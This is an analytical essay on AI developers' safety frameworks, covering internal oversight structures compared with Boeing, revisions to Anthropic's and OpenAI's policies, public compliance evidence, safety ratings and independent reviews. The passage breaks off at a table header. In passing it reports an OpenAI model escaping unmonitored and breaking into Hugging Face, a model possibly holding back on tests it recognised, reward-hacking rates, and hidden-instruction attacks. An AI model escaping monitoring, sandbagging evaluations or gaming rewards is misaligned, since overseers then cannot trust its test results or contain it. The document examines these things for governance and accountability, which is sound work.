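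That year Boeing moved the management of these engineers away from its design teams and business units. An expert panel assessed the result in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), after more than 250 interviews. It found that the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An outsider who saw only the new organisation chart would have thought the engineers were more independent than they were.

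The panel also reported that Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how pilots interact with aircraft, once worked closely together in the Seattle area and set the standard for the industry. Their influence declined after Boeing reorganised, decentralised, cut staff and moved its headquarters. These changes overlapped, so decentralisation may not be the only cause. Still, delegated engineers at Boeing's more distant sites told the panel that they felt isolated and had little organised mentoring, so distance probably contributed. An AI company that divides a few biologists and security experts among several teams could have the same problem.

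### How far the comparison applies

Boeing changed its structure under outside pressure. HSToday reported that the company agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA had alleged, among other things, that Boeing put undue pressure on delegated staff. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one. The FAA must approve an aircraft, but no American agency has to approve a new AI model before release. Safety therefore depends more on an AI company's internal checks, and fewer outsiders can make the company fix them.

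Banks and aircraft makers also find out when they have failed. A bank can count its bad loans every quarter, and a plane crash is obvious. An AI company has no such regular signal about catastrophic risks, so it could mistake luck for evidence that its arrangement is safe. Investors may not correct this mistake. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions had higher share returns during the financial crisis, but not in ordinary years.

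AI companies also have to decide faster than aircraft makers. OpenAI took a few days to conclude that Astra might be Critical, while Boeing spent years developing the 737 MAX. Specialists who already know the model have an advantage here, because a separate team that had to start from the beginning might not finish before the decision.

None of this evidence directly compares a central team with a distributed one, but it suggests a sensible combination in which specialists work close to the models and an independent body controls the standards and can stop a release. OpenAI could adopt this without rebuilding the Preparedness team in its old form. The combination will work only under certain conditions, which a fully central or distributed arrangement would also need.

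### What either arrangement needs

An AI company needs a named person responsible for each risk, and another who is responsible for the overall judgement and has to understand how the risks combine. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The engineers on the programme reported to the heads of their own disciplines, and he told the House committee's staff that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". The staff concluded that this structure seemed to have weakened both oversight and accountability. The engineers' separate reporting lines did not help when the person approving the design did not understand the system.

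The specialists also need managers outside product delivery to oversee their pay and promotion as well as their daily work. At Boeing, the supervisor who controlled a delegated engineer's salary also helped assess the engineer's work for the FAA. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing such supervisors from the assessment.

A specialist who loses an argument needs the right to appeal to someone more senior, and to be heard before that person decides. FAA employees told the panel that their own managers had sometimes agreed with Boeing to overrule both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated engineers without consulting either group. At an AI company, the final appeal should go to the board, because the specialist may be disputing the chief executive's decision.

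The specialists' budget needs to be protected from the people whose work they might delay. The Columbia board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the technical authority directly, so that the shuttle programme could not cut the authority's funding. The board had reason to worry, because NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. At an AI company, the protected budget has to include computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get.

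Finally, the company has to keep a written record of dissent and of its reply. Boeing gave its reasons for dismissing the danger of repeated MCAS activation in a June 2016 email summarising a meeting of pilots, but not in the formal certification records. Anthropic's directors receive the internal criticism of its Risk Reports, but OpenAI has not said whether its record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions includes members' dissenting views. Without a record, investigators have to rely on people's memories. When House staff asked Teal four questions about Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, he answered each time that he did not recall.

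## When does rewriting a framework amount to abandoning it?

A right of appeal and a record of dissent protect a rule only while it is in force, and a company can change the rule. If it does so before any model triggers the rule, it never breaks its framework, and an outsider who compares its conduct with its current policy will find nothing wrong.

Companies still need to be able to revise their frameworks, because they write them before building the models that the rules will govern, and some rules will turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's policy, for example, mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin that the company's methods could not confidently measure. In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not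 have to rush. Doubling a deadline after missing it invites suspicion, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse, and a hurried search for dangerous abilities is less useful than a thorough one.

### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include a security standard against the theft of a model's weights. Version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled insiders whom a government has recruited or coerced. On 14 May, version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. After this change, the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who stole weights to sell them, with no government involved.

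Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic calls the revision minor. Its public list of updates gives no reason for the change, but refers readers to the policy's changelog and links to a redline, a copy of the text with the changes marked.

The narrower standard may have been more realistic. Some engineers need access to the weights to do their jobs, and it is very hard to stop a skilled one from stealing them. Anthropic was also applying ASL-3 only as a precaution, so the immediate risk from a gap in security was probably small.

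The timing is harder to defend. By 14 May Anthropic had probably seen most of its test results for Opus 4 and knew how far its security work had come. If it already met the old standard, it had little reason to change the wording that week. If it did not, it would have been in breach without the new footnote. Outsiders cannot tell from the update which was the case.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

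OpenAI had given itself a broader exception a month earlier. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, the company allowed itself to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever its competitors did. Version 2, of 15 April 2025, has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk, on three conditions:

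- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it;
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the overall danger so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. For example, if a competitor's unprotected model could already teach a novice to make a known pathogen, an attacker would use that model, and OpenAI's strict filters would mostly frustrate legitimate biologists.

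But the conditions become easier to meet as the competitor's safeguards get weaker. A second poorly protected model adds less to the total risk than the first did, and any company can be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, the others could weaken their safeguards until each was only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

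OpenAI introduced the clause the day before it released o3. It judged that none of its models at the time could cause severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so the clause did not free it from a requirement that already applied.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That provision does not require a public acknowledgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without outsiders learning of it.

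### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

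Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic now separately lists the precautions it plans to take regardless of what others do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic kept a narrower commitment that does not oblige it to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness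 and growth.

Some of the higher safeguards also seemed impossible for a single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that its own highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic argued in the policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose much of its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

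How convincing this is depends on how long the pause would last. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed for six weeks, and both remained among the leading developers, so a company can evidently pause for several weeks without losing its position. A company that had to wait for RAND's highest security level might have to stop for years, and the events of 2026 offer no evidence about whether it would keep its position after a pause that long.

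Critics can also reply that every developer can make the same argument. If each one continues because it expects the others to, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer to. Common rules would remove this problem. In December, OpenAI proposed that every developer be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Without such rules, a company that pledges to pause at least shows the others that it is willing to go first.

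Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The warning makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, but it also means that the pledge was weakest when competitors were pressing ahead, the situation for which people most wanted it.

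Anthropic's own review also supports firm requirements. It credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. In version 3.0, the Frontier Safety Roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure through public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal could have delayed a model, so meeting them does not show that the Roadmap can replace a requirement that can cause a delay.

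Anthropic changed its policy while some of its models were approaching the thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier that month, had not reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. If a model reached that level, the old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that subject for Opus 4.6 anyway, so it probably did not change the policy to avoid writing one.

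The company said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. It had considered keeping the pledge and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but rejected that option. Restructuring was more honest, but the company still gave up the pledge before the pledge could constrain it much.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after its first finding about the model, and then released Astra under version 2.

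OpenAI said it would change the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment, and to suit the capabilities and operating environments of future models. It planned to involve outside organisations but gave no date. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI also told reporters that it was not responding only to the attack on Hugging Face, but was tightening its standards more widely as its models improved.

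The attack nevertheless exposed a gap. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to revise a framework organised mainly around deployment.

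OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but no new version of the framework. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safety cases and stage reviews as current practice but did not present a new framework.

For now, readers can compare version 2 only with OpenAI's own account of its practices, which suggests that the company has tightened its rules. OpenAI has designed its networks so that one compromised service should not be enough to let a model onto the internet, and it applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. But OpenAI can drop these practices without amending its framework, because they are not in it, so they will be more secure once the company adds them.

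### Five tests of a revision

The four cases suggest that the date of a rule change matters, because a company that already knows a model's test results can choose wording that suits them. Outsiders normally learn those results only at release, so they should assume that the company knew a good deal about them several weeks earlier.

Loosening a rule needs more justification than tightening it, but readers cannot always tell which a company has done. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". The revised threshold, which Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach four months later, could be higher, lower or simply clearer than the old one. Readers need to compare the two texts to decide, and Anthropic published a redline showing the changes.

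Its list of versions also has redlines for the other small revisions of that spring, but none for version 3.0, the most important change. Because that version was a complete rewrite, a list of the old commitments and what happened to each would have been far more useful than a redline.

The person who approves a change should not be someone whose plans the old rule would have disrupted. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a better check than approval by the chief executive alone, though directors also have a duty to the company's finances. OpenAI's process begins with the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership appoints.

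Finally, the old rule should apply until the new one is ready. Otherwise a company could announce a review and treat its framework as suspended while the review lasted.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, would prevent some of these disputes. A company that followed it would review its framework at least once a year and after any material change, keep a changelog, and define at least one level of risk beyond what its current models can do. A change made at a scheduled review is less suspicious than one made a week before a release, and a company that has defined the next level early has less room to shape it around a particular model.

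| Test | Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | OpenAI's rewrite, announced August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change come before the evidence? | Probably not: eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Yes: no OpenAI model had reached High | Only just: models were approaching some thresholds | No: 11 days after OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
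| Did it loosen or tighten the rules? | Loosened | Loosened, with conditions | Loosened the duty to pause; added regular Risk Reports | Tightened practice; new text not yet available |
| Who approved it? | The board, under the policy's rules | OpenAI did not name an approver in the clause | The board, under the old policy's rules | Nobody yet, as far as outsiders know |
| Did the company publish reasons and a comparison? | A redline, but no reason in the list of updates | Reasons and a summary of the main changes | Detailed reasons; no redline listed | Reasons only |
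| Did the old rule apply in the meantime? | Yes, but Anthropic changed it just before it would have mattered | Yes, though no model had triggered it | Yes: Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 under it | Yes: OpenAI applied version 2 to Astra |
| Judgement | A narrow exception with suspicious timing | A defensible revision that OpenAI could misuse | Anthropic abandoned the pledge but kept a framework | Too early to judge |

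When OpenAI publishes its new version, readers should first check the instruction to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI could strengthen it by specifying which work must stop and from when, which version 2 leaves unclear. Or it could replace the halt with a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, as in its Frontier Governance Framework. That might be reasonable now that OpenAI has some experience of securing a Critical model. But OpenAI would be loosening its strictest rule with such a model already on the market, so it would need to explain the change much more fully than a new monitoring requirement that it already meets.

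## What can outsiders learn from public documents?

Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with what the company later does. They can pick one promise, work out what public evidence there would be if the company kept it, and look for that evidence. This needs no special access, and watchdog groups have used it to accuse both xAI and OpenAI of breaking their promises.

### From a promise to a trace

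A promise is worth checking only if outsiders could tell that the company had broken it. Anthropic's next Risk Report, for example, is due by the end of February 2027, so anyone will be able to see if it is late. xAI's 2025 framework is much harder to break. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, points out that xAI allowed for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could therefore release a model with a bad score and still follow its framework.

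The trace also has to be public. Google DeepMind intends to share information confidentially with government authorities when a model reaches one of the company's critical levels, so outsiders won't know whether it has done so. OpenAI's framework had no written requirement to notify any outside body in the equivalent case, but OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the morning after it reached that conclusion.

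| Promise | Trace to look for | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new frontier model and publish the results | A system card dated no later than the release | Whether the tests were any good |
| Report at fixed intervals | A report with a date | Whether the company left out anything important |
| Make one officer responsible | A name, and an announcement when the post changes hands | Whether that person has ever refused anything |
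| Act when a model reaches a threshold | A public notice, and restrictions that customers run into | When staff first suspected the problem |

If public documents don't show that a company kept a promise, the company may have broken it, or may have done the work without publishing it, or the promise may not have applied. For example, Anthropic did not run its full set of assessments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its policy at the time required them only if a model was "notably more capable" than earlier ones, and Anthropic judged that this one was not. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had not updated the system card for Llama 4 Maverick to match the framework it revised in July 2025. But Meta had released the model months before the revision, so the omission is weak evidence that Meta broke a promise.

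### A worked example: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The table compares promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with what was public by early December.

| Promise | Expected trace | What OpenAI or others published |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which thresholds the model has reached | A finding for each risk category | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement |
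| Publish tests, results and reasons for release | A system card | OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November |
| Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model | A description of them, and limits that users notice | Stricter refusals of cyber requests; looser settings only for a separately approved group |
| Use outside evaluators where warranted | Named evaluators, preferably with reports of their own | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research |
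| Have safeguards during development for a Critical model | Little except the company's own account | OpenAI says it isolated its research environments better and built its Control Room before expanding internal use |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence | None that OpenAI promises to publish | Outsiders cannot check |

A reader can then check whether the findings fit the test results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) ("OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 and limited its help with cybersecurity") reports that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI could have cited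 the Irregular results to argue that the new model fell short of Critical, but it did not. However, the model's predecessor was already rated Critical, so a lower rating would have looked strange.

The self-improvement finding is more informative, because OpenAI had never released a model it rated High in that category. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with admitting this when it could have avoided the question.

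The best evidence about the safeguards comes from outside OpenAI, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening for biological threats. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

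This sequence is good evidence that an unwelcome result led to a change before customers had the model. How much the change achieved is less clear, since OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour SecureBio measured without fixing similar behaviour elsewhere. The fix was also easier for OpenAI than delaying the launch. Every variant with the complete production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection.

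Outsiders can also check whether the company's decisions are consistent with each other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that two weeks before this launch, OpenAI had limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams because the risk of general release was too high. It then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale. OpenAI responds that the public versions refuse more, and says they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. That is a real difference if attackers cannot get past the refusals, but OpenAI reported that the new models were easier to trick than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. It adjusted their refusals afterwards.

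The public record is weakest on whether the tests measured the model's full ability. OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In biology, OpenAI's high-level tests showed a slight decline, SecureBio found mixed changes, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back, but the evaluators may have measured different skills. Readers can see that the results differ, but they would need access to the model to find out why.

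Anyone making this kind of comparison should save a copy of the documents on the day. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI edited the wording of the self-improvement section on launch day. The card has a change log, and a saved copy lets readers check whether the log is complete.

Finally, OpenAI writes that "we determined" the model's levels, without specifying who made the decision. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, the company did report that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model was High in biology and chemistry, but it did not include the group's reasoning or any dissent.

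### Breaches that companies admitted or disputed

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and wrote that it would release a revised version within three months. The deadline, 10 May, passed without a new version or any acknowledgement on the company's official channels, as the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, pointed out at the time. xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Nobody needed inside information to establish this breach, because xAI had set a date. The missed deadline says little about how xAI tested its models in the meantime.

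In Google's case, the dispute was over what counts as a release. The company had promised governments to report on its significant models, but on 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google said that this version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow. It published a short one about three weeks after the model became available. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

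The experimental label is a poor excuse for the delay, since people could misuse the model whatever Google called it. The missing information also mattered. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels but set off an early-warning alert for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This suggests that the framework was influencing Google's decisions, even though the company was slow to report them.

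Anthropic reported several of its own lapses in its October 2024 review. Besides finishing the set of tests three days late, it found that staff had been unclear about where to record changes to provisional tests. In some tests, they might also have gotten slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. Outsiders would probably never have discovered them. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for its own mistakes and publishing them, though small mistakes are easy to admit, and Anthropic itself chose which ones to describe and judged how serious they were.

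The most disputed case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, released on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its launches to get that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the Midas Project's complaint. The group argued that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against both misuse and misalignment at the High level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. California law has required large AI companies to follow their own frameworks since January 2026.

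OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

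OpenAI's critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because one of its earlier, weaker models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

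OpenAI's defence was that it did not need the safeguards, so the dispute is mainly about what the rule means. Fortune (2026) quotes the protections OpenAI did list: safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement supported by threat intelligence. Most of these deal with people who misuse a model. OpenAI may have intended its narrower reading all along, but it published that reading only with the first model to which the rule would have applied. It could have amended the framework beforehand, but instead it explained the rule in the system card, which had the benefit of an amendment without the formal procedure.

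### What the ratings measure

Several organisations check many promises at once and publish a score. Some score what a framework's text contains, and others score what a company does. The same company can do well on one type of score and badly on the other.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses risk management, scores companies mainly on what they commit to in their policies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. A cautious company with a vague policy could therefore score lower than a reckless one with a better policy document.

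*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies in more detail. It scores each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute a particular judgement without rejecting the whole rating. The criteria follow earlier work by Campos and colleagues, so this rating and SaferAI's are not independent.

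Percentages from different ratings are not comparable. Before Google DeepMind had published any framework, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48% for their published safety policies. SaferAI later gave Google DeepMind 20%. The Centre had scored a broader set of policies, with fewer demands for precise thresholds, so the lower score does not mean that Google DeepMind became much worse.

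A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about carrying out the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But a company can guard its weights well without disclosing how, so a zero may mean poor security or just poor disclosure.

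The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
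|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute's overall grade covers both what companies write and what they do. It grades frameworks, the tests companies have carried out, and harm their products may have caused in separate areas, and it also grades companies' positions on regulation. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by, for example, publishing more about its models, so the separate grades and the evidence behind them are more useful for judging whether a framework works.

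OpenAI's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain this, since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The summer edition added indicators on major incidents and military use, which may account for part of the change. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, and Axios led *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) with this criticism. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices.

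In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures how models behave rather than assessing companies' frameworks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A single grade for a company would hide the fact that its models can be among the best on one risk and the worst on another.

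Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Other testers should therefore repeat the evaluation of Astra, although this connection does not make the result wrong.

### How much a sign is worth

A company with a nominal framework can publish system cards on time, answer surveys and write a detailed policy. To judge how much a sign should change a reader's mind, the reader can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the framework works divided by the probability of seeing it if the framework is nominal. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

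new odds = earlier odds × (probability of the sign if working ÷ probability of the sign if nominal)

Suppose a reader begins undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Sign | Probability if working | Probability if nominal | Likelihood ratio | New odds that the framework works | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card on time | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | About 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
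| System card late | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Costly delay of a release | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| No costly delay | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | About 0.74 to 1 | 42% |

Publishing a model or system card on time is weak evidence that a company's framework is working, because almost any company can do it. Publishing one late is much stronger evidence that the framework is only nominal. A costly release delay is strong evidence of a working framework, because such delays are much rarer under a nominal one. They are rare even under a working framework, however, so the absence of a delay is only weak evidence against it.

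Publishing system cards on time is weak evidence that a company's framework affects its decisions. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6.2 on the day each model was released. If these were three independent signs, the invented figures would move even odds to about 1.7 to 1. But they are not independent, because a company with an efficient publications team will be punctual every time, whether or not it follows its framework. One of the three cards is also for the release that the Midas Project says broke the framework. Ratings of the same document also overlap, so three good scores for it should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

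The ratio for a delay depends on what else was happening. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026, soon after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company might well have paused then even with a nominal framework. If the probabilities in that situation were 0.60 and 0.40 (also invented), the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 6, and even odds would move only to 3 to 2.

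A lack of delays is no evidence against a company's framework if none of its models has come near a threshold. Signs that are easy to produce also become less informative once companies know that outsiders look for them. If raters start rewarding change logs, for instance, companies with nominal frameworks will publish them too.

### What leaves no public trace

Outsiders mostly see the models that companies release, and a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI's rule on large-scale internal use of a High model is hard to check because outsiders don't know when such use begins or how many employees and agents are involved. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. Even if OpenAI adopted the recommendation, readers would have to rely on its own account of the timing.

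An abandoned model may leave little public record. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that quietly stops work on a dangerous model early may have the most effective framework, but it won't publish a system card for a model it never releases. Outsiders who rely on public records might therefore be unable to distinguish a careful company from one that has never had to make a hard decision.

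Overruled objections are the hardest to find because usually only the company's employees know about them. For instance, the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring became public only because a newspaper obtained the emails.

Publishing more figures helps only if outsiders can check them. In late 2026 OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for common limits on AI capabilities. InfoCom reports that the values come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Readers can see what OpenAI claims about its progress and hold the company to that claim later, but they would need the code and the models to know whether it is true.

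## How would an independent compliance review work?

In a compliance review, a company lets an independent reviewer read its internal records and judge whether it has followed its own framework. The reviewer would learn much that the company's public documents leave out, such as whether anyone objected to a release and when staff first suspected a problem.

A compliance reviewer uses records, interviews and system logs to try to establish whether staff ran the tests that the framework requires, whether the right people saw the results, and whether they made their decision before the release. This differs from evaluating a model, which involves giving it questions and tasks to find out what it can do. A company can therefore pass a compliance review with a dangerous model if it took every precaution it had promised, or fail with a harmless one if it didn't.

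A compliance reviewer might settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but an evaluator could not, because testing the model cannot show whether OpenAI meant its rule on misalignment safeguards to cover only models with long-range autonomy. A reviewer could search OpenAI's internal documents to see whether anyone had written down that narrower reading before the test results came in.

Outside evaluators already do some related work. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which evaluators examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. But a framework also has rules about who makes decisions and when, and the Forum's guidance does not cover wider auditing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

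### Six decisions about a review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out six practical questions that a company has to answer before a review can begin. By then, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews, but there was little guidance on how to do them. For each question, the paper suggests three levels of ambition:

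| Question | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
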